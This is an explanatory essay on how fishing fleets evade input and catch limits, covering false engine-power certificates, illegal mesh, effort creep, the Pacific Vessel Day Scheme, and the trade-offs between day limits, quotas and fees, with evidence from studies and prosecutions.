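Some fishermen openly admit to using engines more powerful than their paperwork states. Josep Antoni Cruz, who fishes from Palamós in Catalonia, told the Green European Journal that his family's previous boat had more than 1,000 horsepower and a licence for 500. Another skipper there, Xavier Miró, has an engine of about 700 horsepower that is listed as 427.9 on paper. He recalls that when he replaced his old engine, a 500-horsepower model cost 12 million pesetas and a 700-horsepower model cost 13 million. Cruz says that suppliers pressed him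 to take more power than he had asked for, and that one falsified the data sheet for an engine he bought.

In 2019 the European Commission published a study of engine power on fishing boats (Siggins, 2019, *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power*). Consultants boarded 68 boats in 14 member states and fitted a torque meter and a speed meter to the propeller shaft. Power is torque multiplied by the speed of rotation, so the two readings give the power the engine delivers. They took readings while the boat was steaming, fishing or pulling against a fixed point at maximum engine speed. Measured power exceeded certified power in 51 per cent of the verifications. On 16 per cent of the boats the consultants found only indirect signs of a breach, such as a seal on the fuel control that didn't match the engine's certified output, and on about 35 per cent they found none.

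The 51 per cent is not an estimate for the European fleet, because the consultants chose boats from particular groups, including North Sea beam trawlers, Mediterranean bottom trawlers and longliners off the Azores and Madeira. The Commission had also asked them to follow up complaints about part of the Spanish fleet and one Irish boat, which would tend to raise the figure.

Other problems would lower it. The inspections were supposed to be unannounced, but the study suggests that local authorities in Ireland may have warned owners early, though the Irish fisheries authority maintains that they did not announce the inspections. On one boat in Ireland, the consultants found that somebody had tampered with the engine settings before the measurement, and the master refused to set the propeller blades beyond 72 per cent of their full pitch, so the engine could not reach full load. One French boat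 evaded the check, and the consultants never managed to carry out an inspection in Greece. The study therefore shows that false power ratings occur in several countries and types of fishing, but not how common they are.

Oceana's *Engines Under Control* (2025) gives a much higher figure for trawlers and purse seiners in the Spanish Mediterranean. Of 50 boats, 94 per cent appeared to have more power than their certificates stated, sometimes up to eight times as much, and 20 per cent exceeded the legal maximum. Oceana is a conservation group that campaigns against engine fraud. The report's summary cites interviews with fishermen, port staff and industry experts, technical studies and official documents, but doesn't explain how Oceana picked the 50 boats. People in a port are more likely to know and talk about the boats with the most oversized engines, so the 94 per cent can't be applied to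 the whole fleet. Estimates from interviews and documents are also less certain than measurements taken at the propeller shaft.

The two percentages describe different offences, since a boat can exceed the power on its own certificate while staying below the maximum for its type. In 2022 Spain also raised the maximum for Mediterranean trawlers from 500 horsepower to 904. Oceana's 20 per cent counts boats above the new maximum, so the share above the old one must have been at least as high. Miró's unchanged 700-horsepower engine was above the old maximum and is below the new one, but it still exceeds his certificate by 272 horsepower. To register the extra power, he would have to buy it from the state or from an owner who had scrapped a boat, because EU law caps the total power of Spain's fleet. The Green European Journal reports that experts doubt there would be enough for every owner who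 needed it.

A low number of recorded engine-power offences is weak evidence that boats comply. Spain's merchant marine directorate told the journal it had no precise figures on how many boats it had penalised for excess power. Denmark's fisheries agency suspended its engine checks in late 2022 and did not resume them in 2023, despite an internal recommendation to do so. According to EU Reporter, EU rules will require continuous engine monitoring on certain high-risk boats from January 2028.

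### Mesh size

Dutch boats that trawl for sole in the North Sea must use nets with a mesh of at least 80 millimetres, so that some of the young fish escape. A crew can roughly halve the mesh by weaving lines through the net or putting a second net, called a blinder, inside it. A single Dutch patrol ship covers the area, boards one or two boats a day and detects about one or two cases of this a year. A crew that sees the ship coming can haul in the blinder so roughly that it breaks, which destroys the evidence.

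Kastoryano and Vollaard (2023), in *Unseen annihilation*, looked for signs of the practice in the fish that reached the auction. A smaller mesh catches more fish of every size up to a point, but adds far more small ones, so it should raise the share of small sole in the landings. They compared weeks when the patrol ship was at sea with weeks when it was away for holidays, maintenance or work abroad. Crews could usually find out when it was away because anyone can track ships online. If crews always fished legally, the patrol ship's absence should not affect the size of their fish.

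The data covered 2017 to 2019. Because the size of sole changes with the seasons, Kastoryano and Vollaard kept only adjacent patrolled and unpatrolled weeks, which left 41 with the patrol and 37 without. They used 6,617 weekly landings by 121 boats to estimate how the share of each size class in a boat's landings changed between patrolled and unpatrolled weeks, allowing for weather and fuel prices.

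The smallest saleable sole, 24 to 27 centimetres long, usually made up about 29 per cent of landings. In patrolled weeks their share was 0.56 percentage points lower (standard error 0.18), a relative fall of about 2 per cent. The shares of two larger size classes rose. That fits the use of blinders, which disturb the flow of water through the net and reportedly let some big fish escape.

An average effect this small could come from a few boats that change nets completely or from many that do so occasionally. Kastoryano and Vollaard estimated how many boats were involved. In patrolled weeks, 76 boats landed a lower share of small sole and 42 a higher share, where chance alone would give 59 of each. They divided the excess of 17 by the total of 118 and concluded that about 14 per cent of boats use illegal nets when the patrol is away. This is probably too low, because it leaves out boats that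 switch nets but would have landed a lower share in patrolled weeks by chance anyway. If the boats that don't switch divide evenly, and every boat that switches lands a lower share, the proportion is 34 out of 118, or 29 per cent.

A separate calculation divides the 0.57-point effect, estimated without the weather and fuel adjustments, by the 3.2 points that a complete switch from 40 to 80 millimetre mesh would produce. The result implies that illegal nets affected 18 per cent of the small sole landed. This estimate depends on a research vessel's test catches and on an assumption about how many large fish escape.

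Two further checks gave results in the same direction. The patrol ship never works from Friday to Sunday, so Kastoryano and Vollaard compared boats that fished mainly on weekdays with boats that fished mainly at weekends. Patrols reduced the weekday boats' share of small sole by 2.02 points relative to the weekend boats. The researchers also found that the share of small sole fell by 3.24 points when the fuel price fell by ten cents, and argued that cheaper fuel gives crews less reason to cheat. This second result is less convincing, because a 3.24-point fall is as large as the change they expect if every boat switched from an illegal net to a legal one. Fuel prices probably coincided with something else as well, such as a change in the sizes of fish available, which the comparison of neighbouring weeks was designed to exclude.

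The method misses any boat that uses an illegal net whether or not the patrol is at sea, so it can't measure the total amount of cheating. It also doesn't prove that a particular boat broke the law, since 42 boats showed the opposite pattern. Kastoryano and Vollaard suggest using it to choose which boats to inspect.

The change in landings greatly understates the damage, because crews throw the undersized fish back, usually dead or dying. In the 19 weeks a year without a patrol, the boats caught an estimated 44,000 extra sole of legal size, along with about 750,000 undersized sole and a million undersized plaice.

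### Signs that a regulator can look for

Clustering just under a limit is the easiest sign to find, because finding it requires only the register of boats. The Dutch trawlers bunch just below 24 metres, the length under which boats may also fish in coastal waters. National Fisherman's *Is 49 the new 58* reported that boatyards had begun offering designs of 49 feet 11 inches when the United States required new fishing boats of 50 feet or more to meet a classification society's building standards.

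But clustering shows only that owners pay attention to the limit. La Perla de Palamós, one of the few Palamós trawlers known for honest engine ratings, has 500 horsepower and appears in the register at 499.9. A boat with 700 horsepower and a false certificate could have the same entry. To tell them apart, an inspector needs other evidence to compare with the register, but it need not be a measurement of the engine. The director of a Danish small-scale fishermen's association says that some boats have engines so small on paper that nobody who knows fishing could believe they work. A large boat towing heavy gear with a tiny registered engine is worth inspecting even before anyone fits a torque meter. Other boats certified by the same firm are worth inspecting too. The Green European Journal reports that in the Netherlands one agency had certified every inspected boat with an incorrect power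 rating. Inspectors can also compare logbooks with satellite tracks, for instance where tuna boats in the Pacific misreport the time they spend searching for fish.

| Sign | Response it may point to | Other possible explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many boats sit just under a limit | Exploiting the definition, or a false entry in the register | Owners build to the largest legal size | Measure a random sample of those boats |
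| Unlimited dimensions grow | Input substitution | New uses, safety, cheaper technology | Compare boats that the limit doesn't affect |
| Catch or revenue per counted day rises | Input substitution | A larger stock or higher prices | Adjust for prices and stock surveys, and look at where boats fish |
| Records disagree, such as certified and measured power | Hidden breach | An outdated register or measurement error | Repeat the measurement without warning |
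| Catches change when inspectors are away | Hidden breach | Season, weather or different boats at sea | Compare the same boats in neighbouring weeks |

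## Measuring how far a limit has stopped working

A regulator who has found signs of circumvention must then estimate how fast catchability is growing in order to decide how many fishing days to cut.

Effort creep compounds like interest. If catchability grows by a fraction g each year and the fleet keeps fishing the same number of days, effective effort after t years is

(1 + g)^t

times what it was. To hold fishing mortality steady, the regulator has to divide the number of days by the same factor. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, build this correction into a model of the world's fisheries. Every year they reset the effort target to the target fishing mortality divided by current catchability.

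| Growth in catchability per year | Effective effort after ten years at constant days | Days that would hold effective effort steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | +15% | 87% of the original number |
| 2% | +22% | 82% |
| 3.5% | +41% | 71% |
| 5% | +63% | 61% |

If the fishing power of a day at sea grows by 3.5 per cent a year, the regulator can offset the growth by cutting the allowed days by about 3.4 per cent each year. If the regulator leaves the limit alone for ten years, it has to cut 29 per cent of the days at once, and owners may have spent the decade paying for better equipment.

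### Where the rates come from

The 3.5 per cent is a global average. In *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017*, Rousseau, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the fleets of 167 countries and territories and calculated how much the catch per unit of effort had grown beyond what changes in the stock would explain. This extra growth averaged 1.4 per cent a year for industrial fleets and 5 per cent for artisanal ones, which are mostly small local boats.

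Their unit of effort is the kilowatt-day, so a bigger engine counts as more effort, not as creep. A regulator who counts vessel days has to add engine growth to the creep rate. If a fleet's engine power grows by 1 per cent a year and the catch rises in proportion to power, an industrial creep rate of 1.4 per cent a year per kilowatt-day becomes about 2.4 per cent per vessel day.

Much of the underlying data is estimated. Rousseau and colleagues found figures for only a quarter of countries, mainly in Europe, on how many boats were actually fishing. They applied the average from those countries, 72 per cent, to the rest. Errors in the annual rate at which boats become more effective also make a large difference over such a long period. At a constant 1.4 per cent a year, a kilowatt-day in 2017 would equal about 2.6 kilowatt-days in 1949, whereas at 5 per cent it would equal about 28.

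The fisheries scientists Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly worked from published estimates instead. SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years* reports that their 2019 review covered more than 50 studies and put average growth at 2 per cent a year, matching the common guess Pope mentions. They attributed the growth to equipment such as satellite navigation and echo-sounders. According to *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity* (2019), they wanted to give managers an easy way to estimate a fleet's effective effort. In an announcement by UBC, their university, Pauly complained that most scientists who advise on fisheries policy ignore creep and run short studies that count only nominal effort. Averaging published studies has a weakness too, because researchers have probably paid more attention to fisheries that had just adopted an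 important new device.

Eigaard (2010), in *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries*, used interviews with skippers, gear makers and suppliers to find out what equipment boats had bought and when. He then worked out how each device affected fishing and looked for the effect in catch records.

One of his cases was five Faroese longliners, which fish for cod and haddock with long lines of baited hooks. Between 1986 and 2002, the number of hooks they set per fishing day grew by about 1.3 per cent a year. During the same period the owners changed to skewed hooks on lines fitted with swivels, which raised the haddock catch per hook by 49 per cent. The change made no measurable difference to the cod catch per hook, perhaps because cod swallow the bait whole while haddock bite at it cautiously.

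If the two effects multiply, a day's fishing became about 80 per cent more effective for haddock over 16 years, or 3.7 per cent a year. For cod, the rate of creep was only about 1.3 per cent a year, even though the same boats were fishing the same days. A regulator who cut days enough to protect haddock would therefore have cut more than was needed to protect cod.

Eigaard's method identifies what caused the creep but misses any improvement that nobody mentioned in an interview. The global calculation captures every improvement, but any error in the estimated stock size distorts the rate. The gap between industrial and artisanal fleets may partly reflect when they bought their equipment. Eigaard found that large Danish trawlers got satellite navigation sooner than small ones, and small boats elsewhere may also have had more equipment left to add.

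Some official figures are assumptions rather than measurements. Eigaard reproduces a European Commission chart of the EU fleet's fishing capacity since 1992, for which the Commission assumed that efficiency rose by 3 per cent a year.

### How a catch rate can hide a falling stock

Regulators often judge the state of a stock by the catch per boat or per trap, because independent surveys cost a lot. In the notation used earlier,

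catch per unit of nominal effort = q × B,

so if catchability (q) rises as fast as the stock (B) falls, the catch rate stays level. In Scherrer and Galbraith's simulations, improving technology under weak regulation kept profits up and steadied the world's catch for a time while the fish continued to decline.

This happened in Norway's lobster fishery. Since 1928, volunteer commercial fishermen have reported their catches and the number of traps they use, and scientists have used the catch per trap to monitor the stock. But until about 1980 most traps had a single chamber, whereas later ones had two, which keep in more of the lobsters that enter.

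Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022), in *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*, compared the catches of the four main types of trap. They obtained original traps of each type, restored them where necessary, and fished them in the same area for 12 days in September 2014, placing them at random. After allowing for depth and for whether a trap was inside a lobster reserve, they estimated that the oldest type caught 0.22 lobsters per trap and the newest 0.88.

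Kleiven and colleagues then recalculated the catch rates, giving each trap a weight according to how well its type caught lobsters. Without the correction, their index of the stock rose by 8 per cent between 1980 and 2019. With it, the index fell by 57 per cent. For both figures to be right, catchability must have grown by a factor of

1.08 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 2.5

in 39 years, or about 2.4 per cent a year. Over the whole period from 1928 to 2019, the uncorrected index fell by 70 per cent and the corrected one by 92 per cent, which works out at only 1.5 per cent a year. The rates differ because much of the creep came with the switch to two-chambered traps, which began in the 1980s. An average rate therefore depends heavily on the year in which the measurement starts. It may also be a poor guide to the next ten years if creep arrives in jumps.

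The new traps also had wider entrances, which let in larger lobsters. The average length of lobsters in the catch increased between 1949 and 2000, and a regulator could easily have mistaken that for a recovery.

The correction relies on an experiment that caught only 157 lobsters, and on fishermen's memories of which traps were in use when. But Kleiven and colleagues probably underestimated the creep, because they had no data on satellite navigation, echo-sounders, stronger engines or the move into deeper water.

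### The Pacific's vessel day scheme

Purse-seine tuna boats in the western and central Pacific provide a fuller test, because most of them fish under a limit on days and scientists check that limit for effort creep every year. Crews call each use of the net a set, and they make sets on free-swimming schools or around floating objects, which attract tuna. Most of those objects are now drifting fish-aggregating devices, rafts that crews release and track with satellite buoys.

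The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of Pacific island countries, introduced the Vessel Day Scheme in 2008. They fix a total number of fishing days each year and divide it by formula among themselves and the territory of Tokelau. Each member sells its days to companies, often foreign ones, at or above a minimum price. Searching for fish counts as fishing even if the crew never sets the net, but an owner can claim back days when the boat was not fishing.

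An owner who pays by the day has a reason to catch more each day. Hamer and Teears (2026) looked for signs of this in their July assessment, *Examining indicators of effort creep in the WCPO purse seine fishery*. Both are scientists at the Pacific Community, a regional organisation, and they submitted the report jointly with the Parties' office. The report is therefore not independent of the countries that sell the days, though it discusses the weaknesses of its evidence at length.

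A crew can catch more in a day by making more sets or by catching more fish in each set:

catch per day = sets per day × catch per set

Hamer and Teears tracked all three quantities, along with the size of the boats. They also divided the catch per day of skipjack, the main species caught, by the estimated skipjack stock to get a rough measure of catchability. The catch figures below are for the Parties' waters.

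| Indicator | Change from 2021–22 to 2023–24 | Trend per year since 2007 or 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets per day | +10% | 0% |
| Catch per set | −2% | 0% |
| Catch per day | +8% | 0% |
| Skipjack catch per day ÷ skipjack stock | −3% | 0% |
| Vessel tonnage | +4% | +1% |
| Capacity of fish wells | +16% | +1% |

Sets per day, catch per set and catch per day have shown no clear trend since 2008. Hamer and Teears rounded the trends to whole percentages, so growth of 0.4 per cent a year would appear as zero but still add up to about 6 per cent by 2024.

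Average catch per set can mislead when the mix of sets changes. Catch per set recently rose by 6 per cent on floating objects and 5 per cent on free schools, but the combined average fell because crews made about 11,800 more sets on free schools in 2024 than in 2023. Those sets catch only about half as much as sets on floating objects, because many of them fail.

The first edition of the assessment had found more sign of creep. In *Examining indicators of effort creep in the WCPO purse seine fishery*, Pilling, Tidd and colleagues (2016) reported that sets per day rose gradually between 2005 and 2015. They counted fishing days from the crews' logbooks, but from about 2010 crews increasingly logged searching as transit, which doesn't count as fishing. If a boat makes 90 sets in 100 days of fishing and searching, and the crew logs ten of the search days as transit, the logbook shows 90 sets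 in 90 days, and the rate appears to have risen from 0.9 to 1 sets per day.

Since 2022 the assessment has instead estimated fishing days from satellite tracking, using each boat's position and speed. By this estimate, crews in the Parties' waters make just under one set per day, with no upward trend. Observers on board also recorded no sustained rise in the number of sets on days when the crew used the net. But the misreported days may not explain the whole difference between the two editions, because Pilling and colleagues studied an earlier period and included waters between the islands of some countries, where the scheme doesn't apply.

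Crews may have logged searching as transit to help owners claim days back, though Hamer and Teears don't establish the reason. If owners were reclaiming more and more search days, the catch per paid day would rise even if the catch per tracked day stayed flat. The tracking data show more days than the scheme's records, but the two have followed similar trends since the scheme's early years, so such an increase doesn't seem to be happening on a large scale.

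Hamer and Teears warn that a flat catch rate could still hide creep if the stock were shrinking, as it did with the lobsters. Tuna also swim in schools, so the catch per set can stay high while the stock declines. They therefore compare the catch with the stock. The latest stock assessment, from 2025, estimates that the amount of skipjack has been fairly steady since the scheme began, which implies that catchability was steady too.

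The previous stock assessment, from 2022, had implied that catchability was rising by 2 per cent a year, enough to add 22 per cent to effective effort in a decade. The argument that the limit still works therefore depends largely on which estimate of the stock is right. Pilling and colleagues regard catchability from stock assessments as the best indicator in theory, but point out that it assumes the assessment is correct and becomes available only when scientists produce a new one. The next assessment is due in 2028.

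The calculation can also become circular. Eigaard notes that many stock assessments use the fleet's catch rate to estimate the number of fish. If scientists don't correct that rate for creep, they will overestimate the stock, and dividing the catch by that overestimate will hide the creep.

Even if catchability is steady on average, it may be rising for particular fleets or in particular countries' waters. Hamer and Teears also lack figures on how many drifting devices each boat monitors, and that number could affect how much the boat catches in a day.

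They did find creep before the scheme started. From 1990 until about 2007, the catch per set rose on floating objects but not on free schools. In those years drifting devices replaced natural logs as the main floating object, and affordable satellite buoys made the devices easier to find again. Hamer and Teears think this was probably the most important period of effort creep in the fishery's history.

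### Whether the limit caused the creep

Whether catchability rose and whether the limit caused the rise are separate questions that are easily confused. A regulator deciding how many days to allow needs only the rate. Creep of 2 per cent a year calls for the same cut whether owners bought sonar because their days were limited or because sonar became cheaper. The cause matters when the regulator is deciding whether to keep the limit, because creep that would have happened anyway isn't a drawback of the limit.

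The Faroe Islands replaced catch limits with limits on fishing days in 1996. The number of hooks longliners used per day grew by about 1.9 per cent a year before the change and by 0.8 or 0.9 per cent a year after it. Eigaard doubts that the rates really differ and concludes that the growth came mostly from technological development that was already under way. Someone who looked only at the records after 1996 might have blamed the new rule.

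Faroese pair trawlers, which tow one net between two boats, seem to have responded differently. Eigaard cites research by Thomsen showing that their daily catch of saithe rose by 50 per cent after the switch to limits on fishing days. Owners had replaced old boats with modern ones that had the same registered capacity but could tow faster and for longer. This looks much more like a response to the rule, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a larger saithe stock or an old fleet that was due for replacement.

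A limit can also raise average catchability even if nobody improves a boat. Suppose five boats catch 10 tonnes a day each and five catch 6, an average of 8. If the government buys out two of the weaker boats, the average rises to 8.5. The fleet loses 20 per cent of its boats but only 15 per cent of its catch. Eigaard reports that the boats which leave under such programmes are often the oldest and least efficient. This part of the creep comes from the limit, or at least from how the government applied it.

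In the Pacific, the scheme can't have caused most of the creep that Hamer and Teears found, because it happened before 2008. The flat trend since then doesn't show that the scheme had no effect, since nobody knows what catchability would have done without it. To find out, an analyst would need a similar fleet that was free of the limit:

effect of the limit = change in the growth rate of catchability in the limited fleet − change in the growth rate in the comparison fleet

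The analyst would measure both changes from the years before the limit to the years after it, using the same measure of catchability for both fleets and allowing for changes in the stock. The fleets would need to have access to the same technology and get similar prices for their fish. Boats fishing outside the Parties' waters are a poor comparison because they also face limits on days or catches.

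French purse seiners in the Indian Ocean are a better candidate. They also use drifting devices but fish outside the day scheme, in an ocean where managers adopted a catch limit for yellowfin tuna in 2016. In *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity*, Tidd, Floc'h and colleagues (2023) compared each boat with the best performers in the fleet, given its size, engine, days at sea and number of sets. They counted increases in what the best performers caught from the same inputs as technical change. For sets on floating objects, technical change averaged 3.6 per cent a year between 1992 and 2019, and 8.0 per cent a year from 2007 onwards. If both figures are compound rates, there was almost no technical change before 2007. For sets on free schools, the average was 2.1 per cent a year.

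The French boats' gains on floating objects thus came mainly after 2007, just when the gains in the Pacific stopped. Taken at face value, this suggests that the day scheme limited creep. Hamer and Teears give some reasons why it might have. A boat can't follow a drifting device into a country's waters without access rights and days to use there, and the scheme charges larger boats more for each day, which discourages owners from building them.

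However, Tidd and colleagues measured the performance of the best boats, while Hamer and Teears measured average catches. An analyst could apply one method to both fleets, using data from the early 1990s onwards. The Pacific countries also introduced closed periods for fishing on drifting devices, and limits on the high seas, at about the same time as the day scheme. Isolating the scheme's effect would therefore require a comparison with boats that came under these other rules but did not have to buy days.

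## Choosing between limits on inputs, catches and prices

A regulator who limits fishing days has to keep cutting them as boats improve. The main alternatives are to limit the catch or to charge for fishing. A catch limit can cover the whole fleet, with officials closing the season once the boats have landed the permitted weight. Or the regulator can divide the total allowable catch into individual transferable quotas, which give each owner a share of the catch and can be sold. A fee makes each extra fish, or each extra day, less profitable, but it sets no maximum.

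| Instrument | What owners can still change | What the regulator must observe | Common ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Every other input, and where and how crews fish | The limited input | Substitution, arguing over definitions, false certificates |
| Fleet-wide catch limit with a season closure | The number and power of boats, and how fast they fish | The fleet's total catch, quickly enough to close on time, and the size of the stock | Racing to catch fish before the closure, unreported landings |
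| Individual transferable quotas | All inputs and the timing of trips | Each owner's catch of each species, and the size of the stock | Discarding cheap fish, reporting one species as another, unreported landings |
| Fee on the catch | All inputs, the timing of trips and the amount caught | Each owner's catch, and the prices and costs needed to set the fee | Unreported or misdescribed fish |

### The race under a fleet-wide limit

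Let Q be the fleet's catch limit, N the number of boats and h the weight of fish each boat lands per day. The season then lasts

T = Q ÷ (N × h) days.

In a fleet of 400 boats, an owner who doubles h almost doubles his share of the catch, because one better boat hardly shortens the season. If all 400 owners do the same, the season lasts half as long and each boat lands what it landed before, but every owner has paid for the new equipment.

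*Instrument choice in a fishery* (Boyce, 2004) models the result when anybody may enter. The fishery has more boats, more gear in total and a shorter season than it would under the arrangement that gets the most value from the same catch. The model assumes that boats and gear have no other use once the season closes.

The Pacific halibut fishery in British Columbia shows how far the race can go. In 1979 the government issued 435 licences although only about 300 boats were fishing, and it later also limited boat length and gear. In *Controlling excess capacity in common-pool resource industries*, Squires, Jeon and colleagues give the figures for the years before and after individual quotas began in 1991.

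| Year | Season (days) | Active boats | Catch (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 65 | 333 | 5.7 |
| 1982 | 61 | 301 | 5.5 |
| 1983 | 24 | 305 | 5.4 |
| 1988 | 14 | 435 | 12.9 |
| 1990 | 6 | 435 | 8.6 |
| 1991 | 214 | 433 | 7.2 |
| 1992 | 240 | 431 | 7.6 |
| 1993 | 245 | 351 | 10.6 |
| 1996 | 245 | 281 | 9.5 |

Between 1980 and 1990 the catch per open day rose about 16-fold while the number of boats rose by 31 per cent, so the average boat was landing nearly 13 times as much per open day. Boats carried more crew and fished for more hours a day. Some of the increase probably had other causes, since halibut may have been more plentiful and not every boat will have fished on all 65 days in 1980. But the number of boats was clearly a poor guide to how long the season could last. From 1982 to 1983 the season shrank from 61 days to 24, although there were only four more boats and the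 catch was slightly smaller.

The race was worse in Alaska, where no licence cap kept newcomers out. The halibut season lasted about 125 days in 1975. Knapp reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that in the years just before individual quotas, the fleet took its catch in two or three openings of 24 hours each. Officials set the dates in advance, and Boyce notes that some openings fell during fierce storms.

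Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski add in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* that the fleet sometimes exceeded the limit because officials couldn't track the catch fast enough to stop the fishing in time. Crowded boats tangled and lost their gear, and crews had less reason to fish safely. Processors received a year's halibut in a few days and had to freeze most of it, so fishermen got a lower price.

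But a short season doesn't prove that a fleet is too big. The FAO points out that most of the boats and crews in the Alaska halibut fishery worked in other fisheries for the rest of the year. Hurried handling, lost gear and the risk to crews were as much a part of the waste as idle boats.

### The case for individual quotas

A group of halibut fishermen in British Columbia asked for individual quotas. They expected that the government would no longer need to shorten the season, and that more profitable boats could expand by buying quota from less profitable ones. A majority of fishermen voted for the change in 1990.

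They argue that under a fleet-wide limit, somebody else catches any fish a skipper leaves in the water, whereas a quota owner can come back for it in better weather or when the price is higher. The quota owner's income therefore depends on cutting costs and selling better fish rather than on catching fish quickly, and a faster engine is worth buying only if it saves more money than it costs.

The season grew from 6 days to 214 in the first year. The fleet hardly changed in size until 1993, because for the first two years an owner could sell quota only together with the licence and the boat. Once owners could trade quota separately, the number of boats fell from 431 to 351 in a year and to 281 by 1996. So giving each boat its own share ended the race to fish, and letting owners trade the shares probably did most to shrink the fleet.

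Owners also sold their fish for more. In Squires, Jeon and colleagues' samples, the average inflation-adjusted price per pound rose from $2.03 in 1988 to $3.85 in 1994 as buyers switched from frozen halibut to fresh. The 1994 average comes from only 19 boats, and the fleet landed about 23 per cent less halibut that year than in 1988, which may also have raised the price.

The fishermen who voted for quotas also had reason to like them because the government gave them their shares for free. It based each boat's share on the boat's size and its best catch in the previous four years. Anyone who wanted to enter the fishery later had to buy quota from somebody who had received it free.

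Alaska adopted individual quotas in 1995. Its halibut season now runs from March to November, and Knapp reports that boats used smaller crews. By 2014, according to Szymkowiak and colleagues, the number of halibut boats had fallen by 73 per cent and the number of quota holders by 44 per cent. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* gives a smaller fall, from 2,057 boats to 1,090 by about 2010, so the size of the fall depends on the years compared.

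Szymkowiak and colleagues don't attribute all of this to quotas. Catch limits were also falling, especially in the last ten years they studied, so owners had reason to put several people's quota on one boat. They also cite evidence that many of the boats that left halibut moved to other fisheries, so a regulator who counted only halibut boats would overstate the reduction in fishing capacity. They conclude that some generations and communities gained from the programme and others lost, even though managers had capped how much quota one person could hold.

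### How owners get round a quota

A quota limits the kilograms of fish caught, but kilograms of fish differ as much as days at sea do. Squires, Maunder and colleagues observe in *Effort rights-based management* that a catch varies by species, size, age and place, and therefore in price. A quota owner wants to fill the quota with the most valuable fish.

Suppose a large fish sells for $5 a kilogram and a small one for $2, that landing either costs $0.50, and that the quota to cover a kilogram costs $2 to rent for the year. Landing the large fish earns the owner

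$5 − $0.50 − $2 = $2.50 a kilogram.

The small fish would earn $1.50 if there were no quota, but landing it under the quota loses $0.50, so the crew throw it overboard. This is called high-grading. An owner with spare quota faces the same choice, because quota used on a small fish can't be rented to somebody else.

The $2 is the shadow price of quota, and it tends to rise as the stock recovers and fish become cheaper to catch. If it rose to $3 a kilogram, the crew would also discard any fish that sold for less than $3.50. A successful quota can therefore give crews more reason to discard fish. Under a limit on days, keeping a small fish uses no allowance, so a crew with room in the hold will keep anything worth more than the cost of landing it.

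The economist Parzival Copes collected the main objections to individual quotas in a 1986 article. They included high-grading, "quota busting", which means landing fish in secret, and what he called data fouling. Scientists use reported catches to estimate the stock, and regulators set the next quota from that estimate, so an owner who hides part of his catch makes the figures used to set everyone's future limit less accurate. Individual quotas give owners more reason to hide fish than a fleet-wide limit does, because each catch an owner reports uses up his own allowance. Under a fleet-wide limit he gains little by hiding fish, since one boat's honest report barely brings the closure forward.

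The prosecution of Carlos Rafael shows how this can happen on a large scale. Rafael owned one of the biggest fishing fleets in New England, where most boats fished under tradable group quotas. He also owned a company in New Bedford, Massachusetts, that bought his boats' catch. Regulators normally compare what a captain reports with what the buyer reports, but Rafael controlled both reports.

Federal prosecutors said that from 2012 to January 2016 he misreported 782,812 pounds of fish, about 355 tonnes. He told regulators that cod, sole and other fish with strict quotas were haddock or another plentiful species with a high quota. He sold some of the fish for cash to a buyer in New York. Tax investigators posing as potential buyers of his business recorded him describing the scheme. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to charges that included falsifying records, smuggling cash and tax evasion, and a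 judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

Reporting cod as haddock keeps the total weight correct, so an inspector who only weighs the catch will find nothing wrong. But it makes the cod catch look smaller than it was and the haddock catch larger. This one case shows that two records are no better than one if the same person controls both, but it can't show how common the practice is, and few owners control both the seller and the buyer.

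Owners have most reason to misreport when boats catch several species together. Suppose an owner has quota for 100 tonnes of haddock and 10 tonnes of cod, and catches a tonne of cod with every 5 tonnes of haddock. The cod quota runs out after 50 tonnes of haddock. To catch the other 50, the owner has to find haddock without cod, buy cod quota, discard the cod, or report it as something else. The shared halibut cap that kept closing the Bering Sea trawl fishery caused the same problem for a whole fleet.

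If many owners run short of the same species at once, its quota becomes expensive or unavailable. Environmental Defense Fund's *Eliminating Discards* (2022) describes two arrangements that can help. Trawler owners on the US Pacific coast share their quota for scarce species in "risk pools", so that one unlucky haul doesn't end a boat's fishing for the year, and the Gulf of Mexico has a quota bank for reef fish. Both arrangements spread the risk of running out, but they don't increase the total amount of scarce fish the fleet may catch.

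### The case for keeping an input limit

Squires, Maunder and colleagues consider catch rights better, in a narrow economic sense, than rights to fishing days or gear, because owners of those input rights still spend money to catch more with each day or piece of gear. They find the advantage less clear once they include the costs of monitoring catches and researching the stock, and the risk of setting the catch limit wrongly.

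A limit on days fails when the estimate of catchability, q, is wrong, because fishing mortality is q × E, where E is fishing effort. A catch limit fails when the estimate of the stock, B, is wrong, because fishing mortality is then roughly the catch divided by the stock, C ÷ B.

| Error the regulator has not noticed | Fishing mortality under a day limit | Fishing mortality under a catch limit |
|---|---|---|
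| The stock is 30 per cent smaller than estimated | As planned | 43 per cent too high |
| Catchability is 20 per cent higher than estimated | 20 per cent too high | As planned |

When the stock falls, boats limited to a fixed number of days catch less, even if the rule stays the same. Boats under a catch limit can keep fishing until they have taken the full amount. Squires, Maunder and colleagues therefore think that allowing too much catch could do more harm than allowing too many days. The comparison assumes that q stays the same as the stock falls, but it often doesn't for fish that gather in schools. And if scientists estimate the stock from catch rates, the regulator still has to measure effort creep under a catch limit.

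The Faroe Islands switched from catch limits to limits on fishing days in 1996, partly because of this kind of uncertainty. Scientists had struggled to forecast how much of each species the fleet should catch, and separate quotas were poorly suited to a mixed fishery.

The Pacific island countries that sell fishing days to tuna boats faced the opposite choice in 2016. In September 2015, New Zealand's prime minister had announced that Pacific leaders had endorsed a plan to move towards catch-based management of tuna by 2025. RNZ's *PNA commits to stay with Vessel Day Scheme* (2016) reports that New Zealand was promoting its own catch-based system to Pacific fisheries ministers in the same week that the countries' decision to keep selling days became public.

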